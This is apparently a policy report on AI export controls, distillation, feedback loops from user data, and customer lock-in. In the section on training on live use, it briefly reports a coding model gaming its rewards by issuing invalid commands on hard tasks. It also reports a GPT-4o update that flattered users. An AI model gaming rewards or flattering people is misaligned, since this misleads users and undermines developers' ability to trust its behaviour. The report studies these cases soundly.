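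Price explains the shift at least as well as fear does. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48, according to Gordon (2026). Even customers who faced no ban used Fable 5 sparingly. Willison (2026) cites billing data from 70,000 companies that use cards from the American firm Ramp. Fable 5 made up 8 per cent of these companies' spending on Anthropic's models in July, the month it returned, while the older Opus 4.8 made up 28 per cent.

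The OpenRouter data don't rule out a loss of trust, because OpenRouter's users can change models in minutes and so have little reason to worry about depending on any supplier. A worried foreign bank or ministry might sign a shorter contract, pay for a backup or choose a model it could run itself. Such decisions take months and seldom become public. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, said that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic sources", but he gave no sales figures.

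### Distillation and how much it transfers

When a company sells access to a model, other developers can use the questions and answers to train their own models to respond in the same way. These examples are more useful if they show the model's reasoning as well as the result. It is much easier for the company to monitor 200 known users than to find the few people collecting examples among hundreds of millions of users, because many of their requests look like anyone else's.

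In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to distill them. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. For comparison, DeepSeek used roughly 800,000 examples when it distilled its own R1 into smaller models. By that measure, the totals for MiniMax and Moonshot are large enough to matter, while DeepSeek's is less significant. However, the totals don't show how many exchanges were useful, and they come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused.

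Researchers have found that distillation can transfer very little or a great deal. In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tasks the examples did not cover. In 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a much stronger open model on just 1,000 problems with reasoning steps written by Google's Gemini. The trained model beat an early version of OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics.

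The difference probably comes from the model being trained. Examples seem to work well when a model already has most of the knowledge it needs and has to learn how to apply it. If so, distillation helps a capable follower such as Moonshot far more than a beginner, and it cannot replace the compute needed to build a strong model. It also means that a developer can partly protect itself without turning any customer away, by hiding its model's reasoning steps.

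People often read too much into low training costs. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on training R1, but that covered only turning an existing model into one that reasons. Training the existing model had cost several million dollars more, and neither figure includes experiments or salaries. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) contrasts the $294,000 with the hundreds of millions American companies reportedly spend, and gives distillation as one explanation for the difference.

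The dispute resumed in July, when Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on important coding benchmarks and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. Moonshot may well have learned from American models, but Fable 5 could have contributed only late in K3's development, because the public had been able to use it for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot announced K3. Older models, which the June order did not affect, had been available for much longer.

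Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that most of the technology industry responded by backing a defence of open-weight models that Nvidia had organised. Anthropic replied that it had never wanted to ban such models. The distillation bill in Congress, which Feith had recommended in June, was a narrower response. Of the steps Anthropic wants lawmakers to take, helping companies warn one another might do more good than a prohibition, because an American court has little power over a company in Beijing unless it has assets or customers in the United States.

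If distillation lets Chinese developers use their compute three times as efficiently, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the lag formula implies that ending all distillation would set them back by nearly six months. That would be a large gain for the United States.

The June order could not have produced a gain of that size, even if it had been meant to prevent distillation. It covered two versions of one model for 18 days, and Anthropic's own rules already excluded the Chinese companies it had accused. The order's added effect was to shut out users from Britain, Japan and all other foreign countries. Almost all the benefit of restricting a model comes from keeping out a few companies that could build a competitor. Shutting out other customers adds little protection and causes most of the loss of trust. Limits based on ownership, with closer checks on the heaviest users, should therefore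 give a government more protection with less damage than a ban on all foreigners.

Hacking skills are an exception because a small criminal group can misuse them without building its own model. It makes more sense to release the full version of a model with these skills only to known partners, as Anthropic did with both Mythos models.

### Encryption, satellite navigation and satellites

William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, thinks the June order repeated an old pattern in which strict American controls encourage foreign alternatives. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he cites encryption and commercial communications satellites as earlier examples. He also thinks supporters of unlimited exports ignore how much of what they sell will end up in China and Russia.

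The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for much of the 1990s. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with much weaker 40-bit keys for most foreigners. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in eight days. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves because researchers had published the methods. By 1999 a team at George Washington University had counted 805 foreign encryption products. The government dropped most of the limits in January 2000.

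Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes, sees this history as a sign that software controls generally fail. The history is a good guide to open-weight models, which anyone can copy, but a poor one to Fable 5. A competent programmer could turn a published encryption method into a working product, but nobody can build a frontier model from a published paper without enormous compute. The encryption controls also did little lasting harm to American software companies, which went on to dominate the world market.

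According to Hoefer, the encryption lawsuits established that the government can control code that has no physical form. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that source code is protected speech, and the government loosened its rules before the Supreme Court had to decide the issue.

Satellite navigation is closer to a closed AI model, because one country runs the service and the rest of the world uses it. Until May 2000, the American armed forces made the GPS signal less accurate for civilians, who could find their position only to within about 100 metres. Users found ways to correct the error, and the US Coast Guard even broadcast corrections for ships. The European Union approved its own system, Galileo, in 2002, even though the restriction had ended two years earlier, because European governments did not want to depend on the goodwill of the foreign military that controlled the signal.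 China completed its own global system in 2020.

Macron's complaint about the switch is much the same, which suggests that restoring Fable 5 did not remove the reason for the complaint. The GPS case also shows that a country can lose its monopoly and keep its customers. Most phones now use GPS with at least one other system, and many companies may end up using several AI models in the same way. But Galileo's first services came 14 years after its approval, whereas a company that loses access to Claude can download a Chinese model the same day. An AI supplier can therefore lose customers much faster, though it can also win them back faster.

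Export controls on commercial satellites are the closest parallel to a rule that was meant for rivals but affected allies. American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, and Congress responded with a 1998 law that put communications satellites under the same export rules as weapons from 1999. A European buyer then needed permission from the State Department for a satellite containing American parts. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space began to advertise a satellite as free of American parts and therefore exempt from the rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. American manufacturers lost market share over the next decade, partly because of the controls and partly because demand for satellites slumped after 2000. A law signed in January 2013 allowed looser rules but kept the ban on sending satellites to China for launch.

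Sakana's advertising after the June order made almost the same sales pitch. The main difference is that European manufacturers had more than a decade to redesign their satellites and find buyers, while Sakana and Z.ai had 18 days before Fable 5 became available again. Competitors can use a single short order in their advertising, but foreign customers would have a reason to pay for a worse alternative if such orders were repeated.

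## Whether usage makes models better

A company that turns customers away also loses the chance to learn from them. Some supporters of exports think this harms the whole country. The America First Policy Institute predicts that "self-reinforcing adoption benefits" will help American companies take most of the world market, and the Foundation for American Innovation fears that Chinese firms would use data from customers around the world to improve faster than American ones. A similar worry appears in competition policy. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* says that larger models may need more human feedback, and more varied kinds, to keep improving. These arguments all rely on a loop in which more users provide more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. The loop exists, but measurements so far suggest that it is weak.

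### How usage reaches training

The simplest signal is a rating. OpenAI can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will like. It can then train the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Few people rate answers, though, and those who do may not be typical users.

How people use an answer is often more informative than their stated opinion of it. A programmer may accept a suggested line of code, rewrite half of it or delete it an hour later. Model developers can record these reactions without asking the programmer anything and convert them into rewards.

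If a model wipes a customer's database while trying to tidy it, the developer can rebuild the situation as a practice task, add a program that checks whether the data survived, and have the model attempt the task thousands of times. Because the developer needs to see each kind of failure only once or a few times, having ten times as many users mostly helps it discover more of the rare failures.

Users also show a developer which tasks people want help with. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mostly on requests that people had typed into earlier models, and paid contractors to write and rank answers. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The project needed only tens of thousands of requests, though, which a company with a modest number of users could collect.

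### What stays out of training

Some of the most valuable usage data is never used for training. OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so the work of a bank or a drug company is normally excluded. Individual users' conversations are easier to use, but the large services let people opt out. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking individual users to choose whether their chats could be used for training. Privacy regulators can also intervene. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and OpenAI then gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training.

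Learning from usage also faces technical obstacles. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the company training a model usually cannot see the environment in which a customer uses it. The company may know what code the model wrote but not whether that code ran on the customer's machines. Real tasks also seldom produce a score, so someone has to turn the error messages or complaints they do produce into a form that training can use.

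Promises about data are harder to keep when one company buys another. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, which makes a popular AI code editor, for $60 billion. Lee (2026), in *SpaceX acquires Cursor to bolster xAI and court AI developers*, lists valuable code data, business customers and a community of developers among SpaceX's gains. Before the deal closed in August, Cursor's staff looked into whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

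A developer can still learn from conversations it does not train on. For example, it can count how often people ask for help with tax forms or old programming languages, and then write its own practice tasks. In 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio that sorts conversations into topics without showing staff the individual chats.

### A test for a self-reinforcing loop

Two numbers determine how strong the loop is. One is the percentage gain in quality from 1 per cent more usage, and the other is the percentage gain in usage from 1 per cent more quality. Their product is k:

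k = (quality gain from 1% more usage) × (usage gain from 1% more quality)

Suppose that 1 per cent more usage improves quality by 0.05 per cent, and 1 per cent more quality brings 4 per cent more usage. Then k is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. If a better algorithm raises quality by 10 per cent, usage grows by 40 per cent, which raises quality by another 2 per cent. That brings in 8 per cent more usage and another 0.4 per cent of quality, and so on. The gains add up to 12.5 per cent, or 1.25 times the original improvement. In general, when k is below 1, the loop multiplies any improvement by

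1 / (1 − k)

At 1 or above, each round adds at least as much as the one before. The gains would keep accumulating until one of the responses weakened, either because the model had learned what it could from users or because few people were left to attract.

The choice of quality measure doesn't matter much, provided both halves of the calculation use the same one. It is easy to mix measures by accident. For example, a company might show that usage data make its model more polite and that customers prefer models that are better at coding, but these findings would not establish a feedback loop, because they concern different kinds of quality.

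A loop with k below 1 also widens a lead only if one company already has an advantage. If two companies have equally good models and equal numbers of users, both gain from the loop and neither pulls ahead. The loop operates within companies rather than countries, because American users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini supply data to three separate developers, which do not normally share it.

### When customer data protect a leader

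Economists have worked out what such a loop would do to competition. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that compete on price, period after period. The value of each firm's product to a customer is

s + f(N)

where s is the product's value without any customer data, N is the number of periods in which the firm has already won customers, and f is what it has learned from them. f rises with N until it reaches a ceiling. The products differ only in value and price, so in each period one firm wins every customer. When a firm can apply what it learns from one customer to all the others, winning once increases its advantage, and it goes on winning.

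A firm that starts with less data can still win. Say the incumbent's product is worth $13 a month to a customer and can't improve. The entrant's is worth $11 now but would be worth $15 after learning from customers. If the two products cost the same to run, the entrant can win customers by charging $2 less than the incumbent's lowest price until its product has learned enough, and can then charge up to $2 more. A patient entrant will accept the early losses.

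Some learning helps only the customer who supplied the data. A thermostat that learns when one family gets up works no better for the neighbours. The family becomes less likely to switch, but the firm gains no advantage in winning new customers. An AI assistant's memory of a user's projects works the same way, and it doesn't make the model more capable. A firm is in the strongest position when it can also use customers' data to improve the product for everyone, because customers then have a reason to stay and a reason to choose the product they expect others to choose.

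In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright list several reasons why customer data often give companies less protection than they hope. Customers may care more about other features, as television buyers care more about the picture than about recommendations. The data may go out of date, or rivals may buy similar data. Rivals can also copy a visible improvement without having the data behind it. This last point is especially important for AI, because distillation can pass on improvements that came from millions of users. Hagiu and Wright also describe cases where data matter more than a simple accuracy score suggests. A driving system that is right 99 per cent of the time is of little use on a public road, so data on the rare situations that only a large fleet encounters can be very valuable.

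### What web search shows

Researchers have measured these effects longest in web search. A search engine records which results people click and uses those clicks to rank results for later users. The usual measure of quality is the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result.

The early studies found that more data helps, but by less and less as it accumulates. He, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, followed queries that nobody had entered before in the logs of two large search engines. Going from 300 to 1,900 searches for the same query raised its click-through rate by about two percentage points. Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found a gain of three to five points on Yahoo between the first search and the five-thousandth. They also found that knowing more about each user helped the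 search engine learn faster from all its users.

Popular queries are easier to answer than rare ones for many reasons, so logs are hard to interpret. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using an experiment at Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020 Cliqz ran the same 5,000 queries through the same algorithm with 12 different amounts of its past user data, from 0.1 per cent to all of it. Assessors then rated a sample of the results without knowing where they came from.

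For popular queries, a fifth of Cliqz's data was enough to get the best results its algorithm could produce, and these were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. A typical rare query came up about once a week, but together rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic. So a small company could match the leader on popular queries and still do worse on most searches. The experiment, done shortly before Cliqz closed, doesn't show whether Google's data would have eliminated the gap, because Google may also have had a better algorithm for rare queries.

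Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied a much larger follower, Microsoft's Bing, and measured both halves of the loop. From 43,991 new queries, they estimated that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, a relative gain of 5.5 per cent. Google has about eight times Bing's share of American desktop searches, so this implies that 1 per cent more data improves the click-through rate by roughly 0.03 per cent.

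To see how users respond to quality, the researchers paid Google users $10 to try Bing for two weeks, and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. These users rated Bing lower, but its market share among them afterwards fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance, though the true effect could be as large as nine points. When the researchers combined both halves of the loop, they estimated that it strengthened the effect of other changes in the market by about 1 per cent, which corresponds to a k of about 0.01.

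The researchers call this part of their work speculative. It relies on strong assumptions about new queries and on data from Microsoft. Microsoft had told European regulators that the need for large amounts of data kept competitors out of search, so the small estimate at least does not favour the company. One of the researchers has worked as a litigation consultant for Google.

The Cliqz and Bing results conflict less than they first seem to. If each doubling of data improves quality by about the same amount, as the Bing logs suggest, a few thousand more searches would improve a tiny search engine a lot and a large one very little. Frontier AI developers, with hundreds of millions of users, are more like Bing than Cliqz for common tasks, though perhaps not for uncommon ones.

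A follower can also benefit from the leader's data by using the leader's products. Klein and colleagues describe a trial by Lei, Chen and Sen at a Chinese search engine that built its search suggestions partly from those of the market leader. When the smaller company stopped using the leader's suggestions for some users, those users' clicks on suggestions fell by 4.6 per cent.

AI differs from search both in how much usage improves the product and in how much a better product attracts usage. A click on a search result mostly helps with that query, whereas a language model can apply what it learns from one bug to many others, so it may need fewer users to improve. Customers also seem to respond to quality and price much more than they do in search. Open-weight models gained 20 percentage points of OpenRouter's traffic in three months, and no comparable shift has happened between Google and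 Bing. If usage improved AI models at Bing's rate and customers responded as strongly as in the earlier illustration, k would be 0.12, and the loop would add 14 per cent to any advantage. At that rate of learning, the loop would run away only if 1 per cent more quality brought in more than 30 per cent more usage.

### Training on live use

Cursor has published some of the most detailed accounts of training on live use. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if there is at least a 25 per cent chance that the programmer will accept it. It gives the model 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, takes away 0.25 for a rejected one, and gives nothing when the model makes no suggestion.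 If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises its reward will not show the weaker suggestions. The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects the next batch of data within two hours.

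The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before for a given number of requests. The main benefit was fewer bad suggestions. Programmers would welcome that, but it is a smaller improvement than a model being able to write code it couldn't write before.

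Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, then updates, tests and releases the model. In a comparison tested on live users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

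These figures roughly cap one half of the loop. If returns to data diminish, 1 per cent more usage can have added at most a hundredth of the whole gain, or about 0.02 per cent. With the earlier assumption about customers, k is then at most 0.09. However, repeated rounds could add further gains, and an edit can stay in the code without being very good.

Training on live use also went wrong in two ways. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer issued an invalid command. Because these examples carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost no points for code it did not write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Jackson and colleagues still describe simulated coding tasks as the main way to train such models. Live use helps mostly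 because the person giving the instructions is the hardest part to simulate.

Academic work also suggests that usage can make models better. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trained models on real conversations and the comments users made in them, and found clear improvements for individual users on reasoning and other tasks. The experiment used a fixed set of conversations, so it did not test whether models keep improving when they are repeatedly retrained on data from new use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* proposes such a loop. The model extracts written lessons from error messages and other results, training builds the lessons into its weights, and the improved model goes back to users to gather better material.

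Reinforcement learning works best when a model can try the same task many times and compare the results, but a user normally judges one attempt and doesn't want to grade eight versions of the same report. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* that this limits what a model learns, because better approaches may go untried. Their solution is to save a copy of the task, let the model make more attempts on the copy, and have it grade them itself, using the user's verdict on the real attempt as a reference. This can help as long as the model gains more from the extra attempts than it loses from errors in the grades. If it works well in practice, a developer will be able to improve its models more with each user's feedback, and a rival with few customers will be at less of a disadvantage.

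### When users reward the wrong thing

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had found the model slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial appeared to like it.

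More ratings would not have prevented this, because they would have measured people's taste for flattery more precisely. The episode also shows that the loop can make a product more popular without making the model more capable, or even while making it worse. That helps a company's sales but adds nothing to a country's lead in frontier models.

Ratings are also least reliable where the frontier is moving fastest. Most users cannot tell whether a long proof is correct or whether a program has a subtle security flaw. Developers have therefore turned to tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code that must pass tests. They can produce very large numbers of these tasks without any users. DeepSeek trained the reasoning in its R1 model largely this way. Its app became popular worldwide after R1 came out in January 2025, so data from those users cannot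 account for the model's abilities.

Comparisons between American companies suggest the same. Meta said in May 2025 that a billion people a month were using its AI assistant, although its Llama 4 models trailed the frontier. Anthropic had far fewer users than Meta or OpenAI that year, but by December 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index. These companies also differ in staff, compute and much else. Still, the kind of usage may matter more than the number of users, since many of Anthropic's customers are programmers, whose work is easy to check and close to what AI developers most want to improve.

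### Where the data go when a model is downloaded

The loop also needs the data to get back to whoever trains the next model. That depends on who runs the current one.

| Where the model runs | Who sees the requests | What the model's maker can usually train on |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's own app | The maker | Conversations, unless the user has refused |
| The maker's servers, under a business contract | The maker | Nothing, unless the customer agrees |
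| Another company's servers | The company running them | Only what that company or its customers share |
| The customer's own hardware | The customer | Only what the customer shares |

A closed model always runs as described in one of the first two rows, or on a cloud company's servers under an agreement with the maker. Much of the use of open-weight models falls in the last two rows. When Chinese open-weight models take more of OpenRouter's traffic, their makers gain reputation and perhaps some customers, but they see only the requests that go to their own servers. Outside programmers also help them by reporting bugs, writing software that runs the models faster and publishing improved versions. This help does not grow in step with the number of users, most of whom send nothing back.

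Cursor is the clearest example of this split. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor built Composer by specialising an open-weight model around real usage. Composer 2 and 2.5 started from Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot paid to train Kimi, but Cursor sees what programmers accept and reject. Cursor has belonged to SpaceX, an American frontier developer, since August 2026, so a Chinese company's free model now helps an American competitor gather data.

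Composer 2.5 is also a strong product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it beat Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower settings on an index of coding agents. It cost an average of $0.44 a task on that index, according to the paper, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor also trained it on many synthetic tasks, so we can't tell how much of its strength came from users.

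The Foundation for American Innovation's warning about data therefore applies much more to services run by Chinese companies than to Chinese models that others download and run. The America First Policy Institute says that over 40 per cent of Africa's smartphone users now have a Chinese model as their default. DeepSeek and Alibaba may learn from these users' requests if the phones send the requests to them, but they learn little if a local company runs the model.

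Exports of American chips have the same limitation. When Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Brazil, no American developer sees what the customers type, and the data centre may be running a Chinese model. Even a full American package may give developers little usage data if the buyer insists that its data stay in the country. Many governments want this, so agreeing to it helps sell American AI abroad, but it can also stop American developers from learning from how that AI is used.

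### What a developer loses by choosing its users

A developer that limits a model to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, loses most of the volume and variety of ordinary use, and some revenue that could buy compute. The Cliqz experiment suggests that the developer can still find common problems with a small sample of users but will miss many rare ones, such as a failure that happens only with obscure hospital software.

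Selected partners can make up for part of this. A partner's security team can explain exactly what went wrong, share the files and try again with a corrected version, which an anonymous user almost never does. The developer's own staff also use the model all day. The developer can still see what people ask its older public models to do, and turn those requests into practice tasks for the restricted model.

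The loss also depends on how long the limits last. The public waited only two months for a model about as strong as Mythos Preview. A developer loses little from a delay of that length if most of what it needs comes from synthetic tasks and expert reports. It would lose more from a permanent limit, especially on an assistant that has to deal with vague instructions from all sorts of people. A model that searches for software flaws needs much less of such usage, because a computer can check whether it found one.

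A developer also gives its competitors less to copy when it has fewer users. Any public conversation that Anthropic might learn from could also help a company that is distilling Claude. Ending all distillation might add nearly six months to the lead, while Cursor's whole programme of live training led to about 2 per cent more of Composer's edits staying in the code. These figures measure different things and the distillation estimate is tentative, but they suggest that keeping the strongest models from the public for a few months may protect more of a lead than user feedback would have added.

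## Whether foreign sales strengthen the seller and bind the buyer

If data from users add only a little to a lead, the case for selling abroad rests mostly on money and customer loyalty. Foreign sales should pay for the seller's research and keep that money from a rival, and customers who have built on American technology should find it hard to leave. Export controls have cost American suppliers money, but in 2026 they cost Nvidia little, because it could sell nearly every chip it made elsewhere. Customer loyalty is much stronger for chips than for models.

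### What controls have cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined American companies whose Chinese customers were added to the Commerce Department's restricted lists. It compared these suppliers, from three years before a listing to three years after, with other American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China.

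The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent relative to the others, and their employment by 6.6 per cent. In the 20 days after a listing, their shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain. The average loss in market value was $857 million per company, or $130 billion in total for the 156 suppliers whose shares the researchers followed between 2010 and 2022.

The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies than they otherwise would have, probably because they feared that those companies would resell the goods or be listed themselves. Three years later, the suppliers had not made up for the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries. But the listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed.

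This is good evidence that lost sales hurt the seller and that rivals make those sales instead. It is weaker evidence that the seller then does less research, because capital spending did not fall significantly and the main results do not cover research budgets. Most of the suppliers made electronics and industrial machinery, and few of them probably had as many other buyers waiting as Nvidia has.

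### Nvidia's sales with and without China

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to the company's annual accounts, breaks down revenue by the country where each customer has its headquarters. The table also includes Nvidia's research spending.

| Financial year ending | Total revenue | Revenue from Chinese customers | Chinese share | Research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $60.9 billion | $12.3 billion | 20% | $8.7 billion |
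| January 2025 | $130.5 billion | $25.0 billion | 19% | $12.9 billion |
| January 2026 | $215.9 billion | $19.7 billion | 9% | $18.5 billion |

In the last of these years Nvidia's revenue from China fell by $5.4 billion, but the company still raised its research spending by 43 per cent. Its total revenue over the next nine months was $293.6 billion. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that China eventually accepted some of the older chips that Washington had licensed, and that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to October 2026. Those sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue that quarter.

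In November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company would stop shipping H200 chips to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia still forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

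Nvidia could clearly have afforded more research. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the October quarter, more than it had spent on research in the whole previous financial year. But a bigger market can encourage even a rich company to do more research, because the company will sell more copies of each new design.

By a rough calculation, if China had still accounted for 19 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2026, Nvidia would have earned about $47 billion there, $27 billion more than it did. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) gives a similar estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion for demand without supply limits. Nvidia spent 8.6 per cent of its revenue on research that year. At the same rate, the extra sales would have paid for another $2.3 billion of research, an increase of about an eighth. That gain would be worth having, but it depends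 on whether Nvidia could have made the extra chips.

The accounts also don't show the AI servers that reached China indirectly, which Nanos and colleagues traced through trade statistics. Nvidia had already been paid for the chips in those servers, whoever bought them first. A ban that buyers can evade therefore costs the seller less than an effective one, and the November rule on rented chips could cost Nvidia more than the earlier controls did.

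### Why a shortage hides the cost

Suppose a company can make 100 chips a year and sells them for $40,000 each. Buyers outside China want 120 chips and Chinese buyers want 30. The company sells 100 chips and earns $4 million whether or not its government bans sales to China.

Now suppose the company expands production to 160 chips while demand stays the same. It sells 150 chips for $6 million without a ban, but only 120 for $4.8 million with one. If it spends a tenth of its revenue on research, the ban cuts its research budget from $600,000 to $480,000. The company could lower its prices to attract more buyers elsewhere, but it would earn less on each chip.

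In 2026 Nvidia was in the first situation, as its switch from H200s to newer chips in March showed. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s by then and could expand production again within about three months. According to the financial site Fintool, Nvidia had told Reuters that licensed sales to China would have "no impact" on its American customers. That could have been true only of chips it had already made.

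The second situation may come later. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it is preparing to sell far more chips. If demand outside China weakens before those chips are ready, Nvidia will want Chinese customers much more than it does now. Crosignani's results would then be a better guide than Nvidia's 2026 accounts.

The controls also send revenue to Huawei, but Huawei does not depend on this money the way a start-up would. It spent about 180 billion yuan, or $25 billion, on research across all its businesses in 2024, nearly twice as much as Nvidia spent in roughly the same period. Factories and memory limit its chip output more than money does.

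### How hard it is to leave each layer

Customers will switch suppliers if the savings cover the cost of switching soon enough. That cost differs greatly between layers of the AI stack.

| Layer | What a customer has to do to leave | What makes it stay |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Buy or rent different hardware, then rewrite and retest software | Years of work on one platform |
| Cloud services | Move data, accounts and security settings | Contracts and trained staff |
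| Models | Change a few settings and test the results | Tasks that other models do badly |
| Applications | Move records and retrain staff | Habits and stored history |

Lock-in is weakest among the largest buyers because they recover the cost of switching fastest. Suppose a rival's chips are 20 per cent cheaper than Nvidia's. A company that rents $1 million of chips a year and spends $500,000 to move from Nvidia's CUDA to the rival's platform would need two and a half years to recover the cost. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on chips and $50 million on the move would recover it in three months.

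Chinese developers had a stronger reason than price to move away from Nvidia, because they could not count on getting its chips. They have found it easier to run finished models on Chinese chips than to train new ones. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers helping, and had gone back to Nvidia's. The next month DeepSeek released an experimental model with software for running it on either company's chips.

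Some training has also moved to Chinese chips. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, estimated in 2025 that it could train a model for about a fifth less by using weaker hardware, reportedly including Chinese chips. In January 2026 Z.ai released an image model that it had trained entirely on Huawei's chips.

Huang was therefore partly right. CUDA did not keep Chinese developers from switching once they had to look elsewhere, and a team that has already rewritten its software has less reason to return. But the orders for two million H200s showed that many developers still preferred Nvidia's platform after three years of controls.

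Lock-in is weaker in the cloud, and governments can weaken it further. From January 2027, European Union law will stop cloud companies from charging customers for switching providers.

Changing models is easier still. Many model developers copy OpenAI's interface, so a programmer may only have to replace a web address, a password and the model's name. DeepSeek and Moonshot also copy Anthropic's interface, so people can use their models in Anthropic's coding tool. A careful company will still test whether its instructions work on the new model. If the tests cost $50,000 and the new model cuts a $1 million annual bill by 90 per cent, the company recovers the cost of testing in about three weeks.

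Switching models in the middle of a job adds a small cost. An AI agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, and providers charge less for text they have temporarily stored. On average, new input costs nearly eight times as much as stored input, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). After a switch, the customer pays the higher price for all the earlier work, but only once.

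Usage has changed about as quickly as these low costs would suggest. In the first week of December 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast handled more of OpenRouter's traffic than any other model. A year later no Grok model was in the top nine. But some customers stay. An earlier study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that about 40 per cent of the developers who took up Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro near their release were still using them five months later, far more than for most models. The study attributed this to people continuing to use the first model that can do a job they need done. A country earns that kind of loyalty by having the best model first, and subsidising exports of a weaker one won't produce it.

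National projects have switched as well. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built versions of its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen in November 2025. A university in Abu Dhabi built its K2 Think model on Qwen that September, then replaced Qwen with its own base model a few months later. These projects, like the one in Rio de Janeiro, show that Qwen is useful and popular, but not that it binds its users.

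### Where people use Chinese models

The ease of switching between models helped Chinese models spread very quickly. Their share of OpenRouter's traffic was under 2 per cent in some weeks of late 2024. Less than a year and a half later, their share among its top models reached 61 per cent. In the week to 22 November, six of the top nine models were Chinese and handled 111 trillion tokens, while the three American ones handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

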